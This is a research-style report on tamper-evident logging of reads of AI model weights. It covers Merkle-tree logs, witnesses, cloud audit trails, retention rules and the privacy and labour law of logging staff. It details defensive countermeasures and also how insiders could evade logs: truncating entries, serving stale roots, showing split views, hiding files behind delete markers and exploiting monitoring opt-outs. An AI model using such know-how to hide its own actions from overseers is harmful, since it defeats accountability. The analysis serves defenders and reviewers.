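Every proof compares something with a root, so a reviewer needs a root that the developer could not have replaced. An insider who controls the whole logging system can change entry 2, recalculate every hash above it and produce a new root that matches the altered log. Only someone who kept the old root can detect the change. A developer can deposit each hour's root with its auditor or a regulator, or publish it, for example in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggest. With hourly deposits, an insider has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. A root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries, though the entry count that usually goes with it shows how busy the log is.

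Deposits also help date entries. If a developer produces a record of an approval supposedly given on 3 March, and the entry is missing from the tree whose root the auditor received on 4 March, somebody added it later. The delay may have an innocent cause, such as a machine that was offline, but the developer has to explain it.

A dishonest developer could also keep two logs, and show an auditor the one that contains an embarrassing read and a regulator the one that doesn't. Each log would pass every check. Auditors and regulators can detect this by comparing roots, or they can rely on witnesses, independent parties that compare roots for them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness receives each new root with a consistency proof, and signs the root only if the proof shows that the log extends the version the witness last signed. If reviewers accept only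 roots signed by, say, five of the same seven witnesses, they can be confident that none of them has accepted a conflicting log, unless some witnesses cheated.

Witnesses do not see the entries, so in principle they could serve a developer's private log as easily as a public one. Witness networks are still small. Transparency.dev, a project of Google's TrustFabric team, reported 15 special-purpose witness devices held by trusted custodians, and acknowledged that the one team was responsible for all of them. Other operators have joined, including IPng Networks, whose *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses that the company runs as a courtesy. Google's newer cloud-based witnesses were still in staging when Transparency.dev described them.

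Cutting off the end of a log is easier than rewriting it, because no earlier entry depends on the later ones. An insider who read the model weights at 02:14 could delete everything after 02:13 and present the genuine root from that minute. To prevent this, the logging system should sign a new root at regular intervals, with the time and the number of entries, even when nothing has happened. (Specialists often call a signed root a checkpoint, which is unrelated to a checkpoint of model weights.) A reviewer who asks at noon and receives a root from 02:13 then knows that something is wrong. This check is easy to forget. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public log of encryption keys that had to add it later, because the first version would have let the operator hide new entries by serving an old root.

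The remaining attack is to seize the machine that writes the log. Schneier and Kelsey designed a defence in the late 1990s, described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere and uses it to calculate a short tag for each entry, which nobody can produce without the key. After each entry, the machine replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101 and cannot run the hash function backwards to get earlier keys. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, so the trusted computer will notice the gap when the log next arrives. When the machine finishes a log, it writes a special closing entry and destroys the last key, so the trusted computer can also detect if the end has been cut off.

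Schneier and Kelsey considered their method worthwhile only for machines without a constant, reliable connection to a trusted store. Most machines in a data centre have such a connection and can send each entry away at once. The method suits isolated clusters, or a collector that keeps entries locally while the network is down. Anyone who holds the starting key can calculate every later key and forge the whole log, so Fernhill's log administrators should not have it. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange preserved in Travis H. (2006), *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures and called it far more practical. With signatures, a reviewer can check entries without being able to forge them.

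### Public certificate logs

Public logs of website certificates show that these methods work on a large scale. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain website. If an issuer makes a mistake, a stranger can impersonate the site. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes version 2.0 of the logging system, Certificate Transparency, which uses Merkle trees almost identical to those of Crosby and Wallach. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. If a log has issued a receipt but cannot later prove that it includes the certificate, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator.

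Laurie and colleagues warn that a log could still show different versions to different people, so users must trust each log. Attempts to fix this weakness led to witnesses.

Certificate logs have two advantages that a log of weight reads would lack. First, their designers want browsers to reject any unlogged certificate, so that an issuer gains nothing by skipping the log, whereas a thief who copies a checkpoint without leaving an entry still has working weights. Second, website owners know which certificates they requested and can spot a false one, but few people outside an AI company could recognise an improper read.

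### What cloud providers sell

CloudTrail includes a form of hash chain. Every hour it can write a digest file, which lists the log files it delivered in that hour and the hash of each one. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the digital signature of the digest before it. Amazon signs the digests, so a developer's administrators cannot forge them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how a customer can use the digests to check whether anyone changed or deleted a log file after delivery. The checking command starts with the newest digest in the period and works backwards, so a reviewer should confirm that this digest dates from the last hour of the period, in case somebody removed later ones.

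Log file validation is on by default for new trails created in Amazon's web console, but AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* lists a separate option to turn it on from the command line. Companies that create trails by script may therefore have unsigned logs without having decided to.

Write-once storage prevents the deletion of logs, which digests only reveal. *CIS AWS 3.2*, a guide from the security vendor Plerion, suggests adding Amazon's S3 Object Lock to the bucket that holds CloudTrail logs. The lock blocks changes and deletion until a date the customer sets. In governance mode, however, any account with a bypass permission can delete a locked file early, and administrators can often give themselves that permission. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the file or shorten the period through the storage service. Google and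 Microsoft sell similar locks that customers can make permanent.

Even in compliance mode some people can still remove or hide the logs:

- The owner of the cloud account can close it, which eventually deletes everything inside.
- An administrator who controls the encryption key for the logs can destroy the key and leave locked files that nobody can read.
- A user with ordinary delete permission can place a marker over a locked file, so that it disappears from normal listings although the old version is still there.
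- The provider's own staff maintain the disks and the software that enforces the lock.

A reviewer who searches a locked bucket and finds nothing should repeat the search over all file versions. Keeping the bucket in an account that research administrators do not control removes most of the other risks. An auditor who holds hourly roots or digests could then detect any tampering that the lock failed to prevent.

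### Events never written and entries false from the start

All these methods show that log entries have not changed since they were written, but not that the entries were true when written or that every event reached the log. If Fernhill's forwarder drops the reads by "eval-runner", the logging system still hashes the entries that do arrive, witnesses sign the roots, and every proof succeeds, including the search proof, which covers only the entries in the tree.

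A tamper-evident log cannot show that its entries were true when they were written. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that once an attacker controls the logging machine, it "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". Crosby and Wallach assume that machines behave correctly when they submit entries, and Transparency.dev points out that witnesses do not check whether the contents are true. Kelsey gave the same warning in the 2006 exchange, saying that cryptographic logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy at the time of writing. Of the five conditions for an empty search result, a tamper-evident log can establish that nobody altered or deleted a record, and search labels can help show that the search would have found it. The coverage and collection conditions need other evidence.

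Confidential computing can make false entries harder to write. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that protected hardware sign a record linking the hashes of the input, the model and its output before anything leaves the protected area. Bicakci claims only that the approved software processed the unaltered input, not that the evaluation was fair. A storage gateway could sign its read entries the same way, so an administrator could not make the gateway name the wrong account without changing software that a reviewer can check. But the gateway could record only reads that pass through it.

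Commercial AI services make little use of such hardware so far. Bicakci notes that Anthropic has published a design for running models this way. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents it as a feature, and that Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex do not expose it to customers of their hosted models. It estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

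### Ledgers proposed for AI developers

Rinberg and colleagues' check for weights hidden in replies needs a trustworthy output log, so they suggest that developers keep two Merkle trees, an inference ledger with an entry for each logged inference and a model ledger with an entry for each checkpoint. Whenever a serving machine loaded a model, prompt or reply into memory, it would hash the data and check that the hash was in the corresponding ledger. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes with a key that no other machine had. Every system that used the ledgers would also keep its own list of the hashes it had seen and check from time to time that they were still in the ledgers, so an attacker would have to break into many systems at once to rewrite a ledger.

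The model ledger that Rinberg and colleagues describe would expose an unapproved model on a serving machine and give investigators an inventory of checkpoints. It would not record which people or programs read those checkpoints, so a developer would need another ledger for reads.

Most other proposals also concern what a model is and how it was trained. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry about an attacker who replaces approved weights with a poisoned version. They recommend that developers sign checkpoints and regularly compare the hash of the model they serve with a reference hash. They consider this much harder during training, because the weights change too often to have a stable reference hash. They also expect that saving the weights and other data at every step would take too much storage.

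*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the amount to record. For each pass through the training data, the researcher commits the saved weights and related data to a ledger as a single Merkle root, and a verifier reruns randomly chosen segments. Exploratory runs stay off the ledger, which is reasonable for proving how a researcher trained a particular model, but those runs also produce weights that a thief might want.

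*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that an auditor can check in four ways. The auditor recalculates the hash of the training data, replays the hash chain, confirms that the chain's two ends match the starting weights and the finished model, and looks for contradictions in the recorded results. The ledger is not designed to prove that each training step was correct.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026), which covers models that keep learning after release, goes furthest in considering a company that wants to avoid oversight. In Nagaraj's hash chain, each hash covers the new weights, the latest training data and the previous hash, so a validator who holds the newest hash can detect any later change to the history. Nagaraj then drops the assumption that the company reports truthfully. If a company must halt its model for a new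 review each time it reports a significant change, it has a reason to make changes without reporting them. Nagaraj concludes that continuous records can narrow the need for periodic inspection but never replace it. Similarly, a developer that would have to disclose an improper read of its weights has a reason to leave it out of the access log.

A developer could reduce that opportunity by making a log entry a condition of access, as browsers are meant to do with certificates. According to Valsorda, the Go programming language's download tool already checks an inclusion proof for every package before accepting it. A developer could likewise keep its checkpoints encrypted and have the key service release a key only after checking an inclusion proof for the request. Nobody could then decrypt a stored checkpoint without leaving an entry, unless they had altered the key service or kept a key from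 an earlier request. This check would not cover copies made through crash dumps, debuggers or interactive sessions, because a running model's weights are already decrypted.

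## How long logs are kept and what logging rules require

Reviewers can use a tamper-evident log to verify that a company deleted only the old entries an agreed rule allowed it to delete, but those entries are still gone. Suppose a log keeps entries for 90 days and somebody copied a checkpoint 91 days ago. A search today would find no entries from that day whether or not anyone had touched the checkpoint, so the empty result is no evidence about what happened then.

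Old records also continue to be deleted while people decide what to do. A team that takes three weeks to begin searching a 90-day log loses nearly a quarter of the records it had when the alarm came. The first step after an alarm should therefore be to stop automatic deletion, and a reviewer can ask when the company did that.

### Default retention in the main cloud logs

| Log | Default retention period |
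|---|---|
| Amazon CloudTrail event history | 90 days, for changes to settings and permissions only |
| Amazon CloudTrail files in the customer's own bucket | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Admin Activity logs | 400 days; customers cannot change it |
| Google Data Access logs | 30 days; customers can extend it |
| Azure activity log | 90 days |
| Azure resource logs | None until the customer chooses a destination |
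| Microsoft 365 audit logs | 180 days on the standard licence, one year on the premium licence |

Google's default retention periods are poorly suited to investigating stolen weights. By default, Google keeps the record of a change to a bucket's permissions for more than a year, but deletes the record of a read of the checkpoint inside it after a month, if the customer logged the read at all. Jackson's *IT log and Record Retention* illustrates the usual mistake with a scenario in which a healthcare organisation investigates an attack that began four months earlier. The organisation finds that CloudTrail's event history goes back only 90 days, although health-privacy rules required it to keep audit documentation for six years.

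### The US federal logging memoranda

Logging rules are usually described in terms of the audit controls in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. AU-2 covers which events to log, AU-3 what each record contains, AU-5 what happens when logging fails, AU-9 how records are protected and AU-11 how long they are kept. NIST lets each organisation choose its own retention period, so a company can say it follows AU-11 and still delete its logs after 30 days. The rules for federal agencies and for payment cards are more useful for comparison because they set specific retention periods.

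In August 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to log and for how long. Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, a memorandum known as M-21-31, sorted log types into four levels of criticality, from 0 for the most useful to 3 for the least. Agencies received a rating in one of four tiers:

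- Tier 0: the agency, or any one of its components, does not keep all the level 0 logs as required.
- Tier 1: it keeps the level 0 logs, protects them and forwards them to a central system.
- Tier 2: it also keeps the logs at levels 1 and 2.
- Tier 3: it keeps every required log and runs software that looks for unusual behaviour by users.

Agencies had one year to reach tier 1 and two years to reach tier 3. Level 0 already included much of what an AI developer would need to investigate a theft of weights, such as logs of access to files in cloud storage, changes to logging policies, and transfers from servers to external media or remote machines. For Google Cloud, it specified Data Access logs with logging turned on for reads of settings and for reads and writes of content. Most logs had to be kept for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them immediately, and then for 18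 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. Google Cloud logs needed only six months in active storage before the same 18 months in cold storage, and full recordings of network traffic had to be kept for only 72 hours.

Young also required agencies to check log files against their hashes throughout the retention period and to send an alert in near real time when logging stopped unexpectedly. An agency that met these terms could not have gone eleven months, as Anthropic did, without noticing that a log had been off.

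Few agencies met the logging requirements. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 3 of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had reached tier 3 by the August 2023 deadline. Another 3 were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0. This is the latest government-wide count available, but it makes agencies look somewhat worse than they were, because one missing log type in one component was enough to put a whole department in tier 0. Agencies blamed staff shortages, technical problems with event logging, and limits on sharing threat information. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the requirements, and as of May 2026 it still listed all 19 recommendations as open.

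On 22 May 2026 the budget office rescinded M-21-31. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must let investigators identify who performed an operation, which items were accessed, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected.

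The new memorandum contradicts itself on retention. Its table of maturity levels lets an agency reach level 3, "Advanced", with only three months of searchable logs, half the stated minimum. Level 3 also requires an agency to list only 90 percent of its machines in an inventory and collect logs from 90 percent of those listed, so as few as 81 percent of its machines may be sending logs. In a developer's cluster of 1,000 machines, that would leave 190 sending no logs, and two eight-accelerator machines are enough to hold the whole example checkpoint.

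The deadlines started on 20 August 2026, when CISA published the technical guidance that goes with the memorandum (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). Agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach level 1 and until July 2027 to reach level 3.

### The payment-card standard

Businesses that handle card payments follow a standard written by a council of the card companies. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* described PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) as the current version in June 2026. Its Requirement 10 covers logging in more detail than any rule for AI developers, and much of it would apply to model weights if the terms were changed.

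Companies must log every individual user's access to payment card data, everything administrators do, all access to the logs themselves, failed access attempts, and changes to accounts. They must also log each time logging is started, stopped or paused, because intruders commonly turn it off first. Each entry must include the user, the type of event, the time, whether it succeeded, where it came from, and what data or system it affected.

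The rule for administrators extends to "any interactive use of application or system accounts". At Fernhill, that would cover an engineer who logs in as "eval-runner" and opens a weight file by hand. It would less clearly cover a scheduled job that reads the same file, since the council wrote the rule for access by individual users. Most reads of weights come from programs, so a version for AI developers would have to mention programs explicitly.

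The other parts of requirement 10 deal with what happens to the entries afterwards:

- Only people whose jobs require it may read the logs, and nobody may modify them. Companies must promptly copy entries to a central server or another medium that is hard to change, and software must raise an alert if existing entries change.
- Automated tools must review the logs of systems that hold card data at least once a day.
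- Companies must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately. The council chose a year because break-ins often go unnoticed for a long time.
- Since 31 March 2025, every company must detect and promptly address failures of its logging. It must record when each failure began and ended and what caused it, and look for security problems that arose in the meantime.

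A developer that followed the last of these would already have the list of past logging outages that a reviewer should ask for, with dates and causes recorded while people still remembered them.

### What AI laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about records of weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers of the most capable models to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased model weights. They should also set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and check at least every six months who is authorised to use software that can access the weights. With such a registry, Fernhill's reviewers could compare the places that hold weights with the places that send logs, and the backup account would stand out.

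However, the registry records where copies are, not who read them. The code's list of security measures doesn't say what an access log should contain or how long a developer should keep it. The code does warn that information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident, and concludes that developers need processes for tracking and documenting relevant information beforehand. Developers must keep the documentation they gather for incident reporting for at least five years. That period would cover a log extract that investigators add to an incident file, but the record of a read that nobody suspected may never be added to one. Similarly, the code's five-day deadline for reporting a theft of weights starts when the developer becomes aware of the theft, so an unnoticed theft would not trigger it.

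Developers can also decline to sign the code and show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but lets them choose the methods. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Neither of these two laws appears to specify what access logs must contain or how long developers must keep them.

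| Rule | Who follows it | Log reads of the protected data? | Alerts when logging fails? | Log retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | US civilian agencies, until May 2026 | Yes | Yes, in near real time | 30 months; 24 for Google Cloud logs |
| M-26-14 | US civilian agencies | Yes | Not stated in the memorandum | 12 months, 6 of them searchable |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10 | Businesses that handle card data | Yes | Yes | 12 months, 3 of them immediately available |
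| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Not specified; registry of stored copies | Not specified | Not specified |
| California SB 53 | Large AI developers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| New York RAISE Act | Large AI developers, from 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers, from 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

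No law or code sets a minimum time for which developers of the most capable AI models must keep access logs, so a shop that takes card payments has a firmer duty to keep its logs than they do. Developers may well keep their logs longer than the shop does, but a reviewer has to ask them to find out.

### A theft discovered after 26 months

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that its signing key was stolen some time after April 2021, and the company learned of the intrusion in June 2023. Suppose someone copied a checkpoint on 20 April 2021, a log recorded it, and the developer began to search on 16 June 2023. The table applies each retention period to that log entry as if the rule had been in force the whole time.

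| Retention period | When the entry disappears | Still there in June 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Data Access default, 30 days | May 2021 | No |
| CloudTrail event history or Azure activity log, 90 days | July 2021 | No |
| Microsoft 365 standard default, 180 days | October 2021 | No |
| PCI DSS or M-26-14, 12 months | April 2022 | No |
| M-21-31 for Google Cloud logs, 24 months | April 2023 | No, by two months |
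| Microsoft's new minimum for identity logs, two years | April 2023 | No, by two months |
| M-21-31 for most other logs, 30 months | October 2023 | Yes, in cold storage |
| Cyber Safety Review Board's advice for signing keys | At least two years after the key expires | Yes |

Only one of the general rules, which the White House withdrew in 2026, would have preserved the entry, and investigators would have had four months to retrieve it from cold storage. Even the longer retention period that Microsoft set after the intrusion would have been slightly too short.

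The Board's approach suits weights better than a fixed number of months because it ties retention to the life of the secret, so the log lasts at least as long as someone could have a reason to steal the secret. A developer that serves a model from 2026 to 2028 would keep the log of reads until 2030. A thief who runs the weights privately might still go undiscovered until after the retention period ends.

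### The case against importing these rules

The first objection is the volume of records, and Vought's withdrawal of M-21-31 is good evidence for it. That memorandum covered nearly everything a department's computers did, including each query that turned a website's name into a network address, and most of those records were irrelevant to any later investigation.

A log of weight reads is much narrower. In the example, 500 machines loading the checkpoint in small pieces produce 125 million entries a day, which would fill about 250 gigabytes at two kilobytes each. Thirty months of entries come to roughly 230 terabytes before compression. Ordinary cloud storage for that amount costs a little over $60,000 a year, at about $23 per terabyte a month. Cold storage is cheaper, but keeping all the entries in a search tool would cost far more. Cost is a fair reason to limit how much stays instantly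 searchable, but not to delete the rest after a year. Privacy law is a better reason to delete entries that identify staff.

A second objection is that a company can satisfy a logging rule without learning anything from its logs. CISA's 2026 guidance concentrates on this problem, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. A fully connected log source can still be useless if its entries arrive late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or consist only of summaries. Amazon's five-minute summaries of data events would meet a rule that only required logging access to storage, but they would not show who read a checkpoint.

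CISA advises agencies to choose which logs to keep, and for how long, based on the questions investigators will need to answer. It also tells them to treat the output of AI tools that search logs as derived data and to keep the original records. This advice is relevant to Anthropic's plan to have AI systems search its central logs, because a reviewer who receives only the AI's conclusion that nothing happened cannot repeat the search. Help Net Security reports that the guidance includes a checklist for whether logging works in practice, including whether staff can tell when it has degraded, and private companies can use it too.

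The payment-card standard is also hard to apply to model weights because it assumes a boundary around the protected data. A company can keep card data in a small, isolated environment and apply the strictest rules there. The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies that rely on this isolation to test it at least once a year. Weights, however, have to be in the memory of every machine that runs the model, and researchers need to work on many of those machines. A boundary that includes the research cluster would require daily review of an enormous volume of logs full of unusual but legitimate activity, while one that excludes it would leave out the debuggers, crash dumps and interactive sessions that storage logs already miss.

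This objection is strongest for research clusters. Systems that store finished checkpoints, hold backups or answer customer requests run a limited set of approved programs, so a developer could apply requirement 10 to them almost as written. On research clusters, it could still follow the rules that don't depend on a clear boundary, such as recording every logging failure and keeping log entries for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

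## Privacy and labour law limits on logging staff

A log of weight reads kept for years also describes the people who made them. Suppose Dana, an engineer at Fernhill, opens checkpoints by hand several times a week. Each entry holds the time and her network address, so a year of entries shows when she starts work, how often she works at night and when she is away. The approval records contain the reasons she gave her colleagues. Session recordings contain every command she typed, and perhaps a private message she opened in the same window.

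These details help an outside reviewer distinguish ordinary reads from theft. But Fernhill collected them to protect its weights, so giving them to the reviewer is a further use of Dana's personal data and needs its own justification. European, British and American law all let a developer record who reads its weights, but they differ in how much else it may record and whom it must consult first.

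### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes a log entry that an employer can trace to a particular employee. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff cannot freely refuse. They usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead. The interest must be genuine, the data must be necessary to pursue it, and it must outweigh the harm to the employee. Under the regulation's preamble, network security counts as such an interest if the employer collects only what is strictly necessary and proportionate. The employer must also state its purpose in advance, collect no more than that purpose requires and delete entries it no longer needs.

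France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applied these principles to detailed machine records in December 2023, when it fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. The company's warehouse workers use scanners that record each task. *Employee monitoring* (CNIL, 2024) explains that the authority objected to three measures of individual workers: scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, scanner pauses of ten minutes or more, and shorter pauses of one to ten minutes. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days.

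France's highest administrative court reversed part of this on 23 December 2025. According to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, the judges found the measures lawful because these went no further than Amazon's interests required. But they upheld the objection to storage and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes their finding that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep "each of the disputed indicators for a long period of 31 days".

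How long a company may keep data depends on the purpose, so two years may be acceptable for a weight log even though 31 days was too long for Amazon's scanner data. Amazon used its data for coaching, planning and appraisal, and CNIL thought weekly totals were enough for those purposes. Fernhill needs individual entries to investigate a theft that may come to light years later, as the theft of Microsoft's key probably did. It would have a weaker case for keeping two years of Dana's session recordings, and a bad one if her manager also used the log to judge her productivity.

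CNIL also fined Amazon because several people shared one account for its video-surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had viewed the images. PPC Land reports that Amazon did not contest that part. Fernhill could cite this when staff ask why everyone who handles weights needs a personal account.

### The Bărbulescu test

The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU, and its rulings also bind the United Kingdom. Its leading case on monitoring at work concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' enquiries. According to the Court's *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), the company recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007 and confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée.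 The company dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

In Bărbulescu v. Romania, a panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the employee's right to private life in 2016, by six votes to one. The Court's Grand Chamber found a violation the next year, by eleven to six. It faulted the Romanian courts for failing to check whether the company had warned him beforehand, had a specific reason to monitor him or could have used a less intrusive method, but it did not bar employers from ever reading employees' messages. It held that a company's rules cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

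The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* lists six factors from the judgment. The table applies them to Fernhill's log of weight reads and to a system that captures every employee's keystrokes and screen.

| Factor | Log of weight reads | Keystrokes and screens of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Easy to give | Easy to give, but not sufficient |
| Extent and intrusiveness | Times, accounts and file names for one set of files | Everything staff type or see, including private messages |
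| Legitimate reasons | Protecting an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars | Weak for the many staff who never handle weights |
| Less intrusive alternatives | Few, since an entry without an account cannot lead to a thief | Logging the files themselves |
| Consequences and use of results | Inquiries into unexplained reads | Discipline over unrelated matters, as happened to Bărbulescu |
| Safeguards | Restricted access and coded names | Hard to add once the system has captured private content |

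Recordings of sessions on machines that hold weights fall between the two columns. They are easier to defend if Fernhill blocks private email and messaging on those machines, because the recordings then contain little except work.

Cameras raise the same issue. CNIL sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 over video surveillance of employees, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Filming staff continuously is a breach unless exceptional circumstances justify it, such as a specific security or theft problem. A camera at a server room door fits that exception much better than one above researchers' desks.

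### Germany

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives works councils, which employees elect, a right to co-decide on technical devices for monitoring staff. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A council can ask a court to stop a system that the employer introduced without the council's agreement.

Germany's Federal Labour Court reads "monitoring" broadly. A device qualifies if it can store performance data, whatever the employer intends, according to GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates*. The Federal Administrative Court, which handles public-sector staff, has required actual "monitoring pressure", but a private developer faces the broader test. SHRM's *Germany* describes a company that gave shop staff headsets from a shared pool, kept no record of who used which one and recorded no conversations. The works council still had a right to co-decide.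 An access log that names individual employees plainly meets the broader test.

This right delays logging but doesn't forbid it. Luther, a law firm, complains that some works councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists possible delays when a council calls in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess an AI system. It also lists the employer's duty under the EU's AI Act to inform the council before using a high-risk AI system at work. A system that searches logs for suspicious employees could fall under that duty, because the Act's high-risk uses include monitoring workers' behaviour.

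A German works council's right to negotiate applies only where no law already prescribes the matter. Since no law specifies what AI developers' access logs must contain, a council can negotiate over nearly all of their contents. A statutory logging duty would leave less to negotiate.

German law mostly forbids secret monitoring of employees. According to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, hidden measures such as keyloggers typically require a specific suspicion that the employee has committed a crime or a severe breach of duty. Open monitoring can be lawful if the employer needs it to protect legitimate interests.

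### The United Kingdom

British data protection law remains close to the GDPR. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, contrasts two banks. One monitors every transaction its employees make to prevent fraud, and needs only an ordinary legal ground. The other monitors all email, which may reveal union membership or health problems, so it must also meet an extra condition for sensitive data. Logging weight reads resembles the transaction monitoring, whereas recording everything an engineer types resembles the email monitoring.

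The ICO lists keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing, for which an employer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people involved. For other monitoring, the ICO still recommends doing an assessment and consulting staff. Employers should not monitor people or keep data "just in case", so Fernhill should record that it keeps the log to detect and investigate theft of weights. It can later use the log for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, staff consent, or the law clearly requires it. If Fernhill shares logs with a reviewer in another country, it may also have to meet the rules on international transfers.

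Employees can ask for a copy of their own data, and a dishonest engineer could use such a request to find out which reads the log had caught. Exemptions can cover some of these requests, but Fernhill should decide in advance how it will answer. Staff can also object to monitoring, though the employer may refuse if it has compelling reasons. Silently dropping an objector's account from the log would be the worst response, because a later search would find nothing for that person even if they had read the weights.

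If Fernhill has grounds to suspect someone of a crime or gross misconduct, the ICO accepts covert monitoring in exceptional circumstances. Senior management must authorise it, and it must stop when the investigation ends.

### The United States

American law restricts the logging of staff much less. No general federal privacy statute covers employees' data. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but employers can usually rely on consent through a staff policy, and a storage log contains no messages. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

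California, where several of the largest developers are based, goes further. Since January 2023 its consumer privacy law has applied fully to employees of the companies it covers. Those companies must tell staff what data they collect, why, and how long they keep it. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, but a company may keep what it needs for security. The state constitution's right to privacy also applies to private employers, so extreme surveillance could lead to a lawsuit.

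The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organise or discuss their working conditions. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, issued a memorandum on electronic monitoring that covered tracking movements, recording conversations and watching computer activity (Ogletree Deakins). The general counsel argued that such practices could be presumed illegal unless the employer rebutted the presumption (Venable, *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos*, 2025). The acting general counsel withdrew the memorandum in February 2025 (NLRB, *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*).

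The withdrawal had limited effect because the memorandum had only urged the board to adopt a new framework (Holland & Knight, 2025) and was never binding. Employers still may not spy on union organising, so a company that searched its access log to find organisers could break the Act.

A developer with offices in San Francisco, London and Munich may therefore have three different logs. Reviewers should ask whether the company filters or shortens the records of staff in any country.

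### Anthropic's opt-outs

Employees may go unmonitored to protect users' privacy rather than their own. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, produced for more than 90 percent of employees. It said a "fairly small minority" had opted out, such as staff who used the agent with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide.

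The exemption therefore protected customers, and it applied to monitoring what AI agents did, not who read checkpoints. Anthropic described separate security monitoring of its servers and employees' devices, aimed at outside attackers and malicious insiders, and mentioned no opt-out from it. Still, an exemption leaves the same gap in monitoring however good the reason for it. A reviewer should ask how many people each exemption covers and whether any of them can access weights.

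### Whistleblowers

Suppose a Fernhill engineer discovers that the audit trail is off on the research cluster and tells a regulator. If Fernhill logs who views its settings, it can list the few people who opened the audit trail's settings in the same month. Better logging makes that list more reliable and the engineer easier to identify.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who report certain serious dangers, and requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out an ordinary infrastructure engineer. California's general whistleblower law could still protect an engineer who reports a breach of law. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation and requires whoever receives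 a report to keep the reporter's identity confidential. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

These laws punish retaliation but do not stop a company from keeping records that would identify a reporter. An anonymous reporting channel does little to protect staff who must reach it from a laptop that records keystrokes. Fernhill could run the channel outside its own network, restrict searches of the weight log to questions about weights, and log every search. If a manager searched, just after a complaint, for everyone who had viewed the logging settings, there would be a record of that search.

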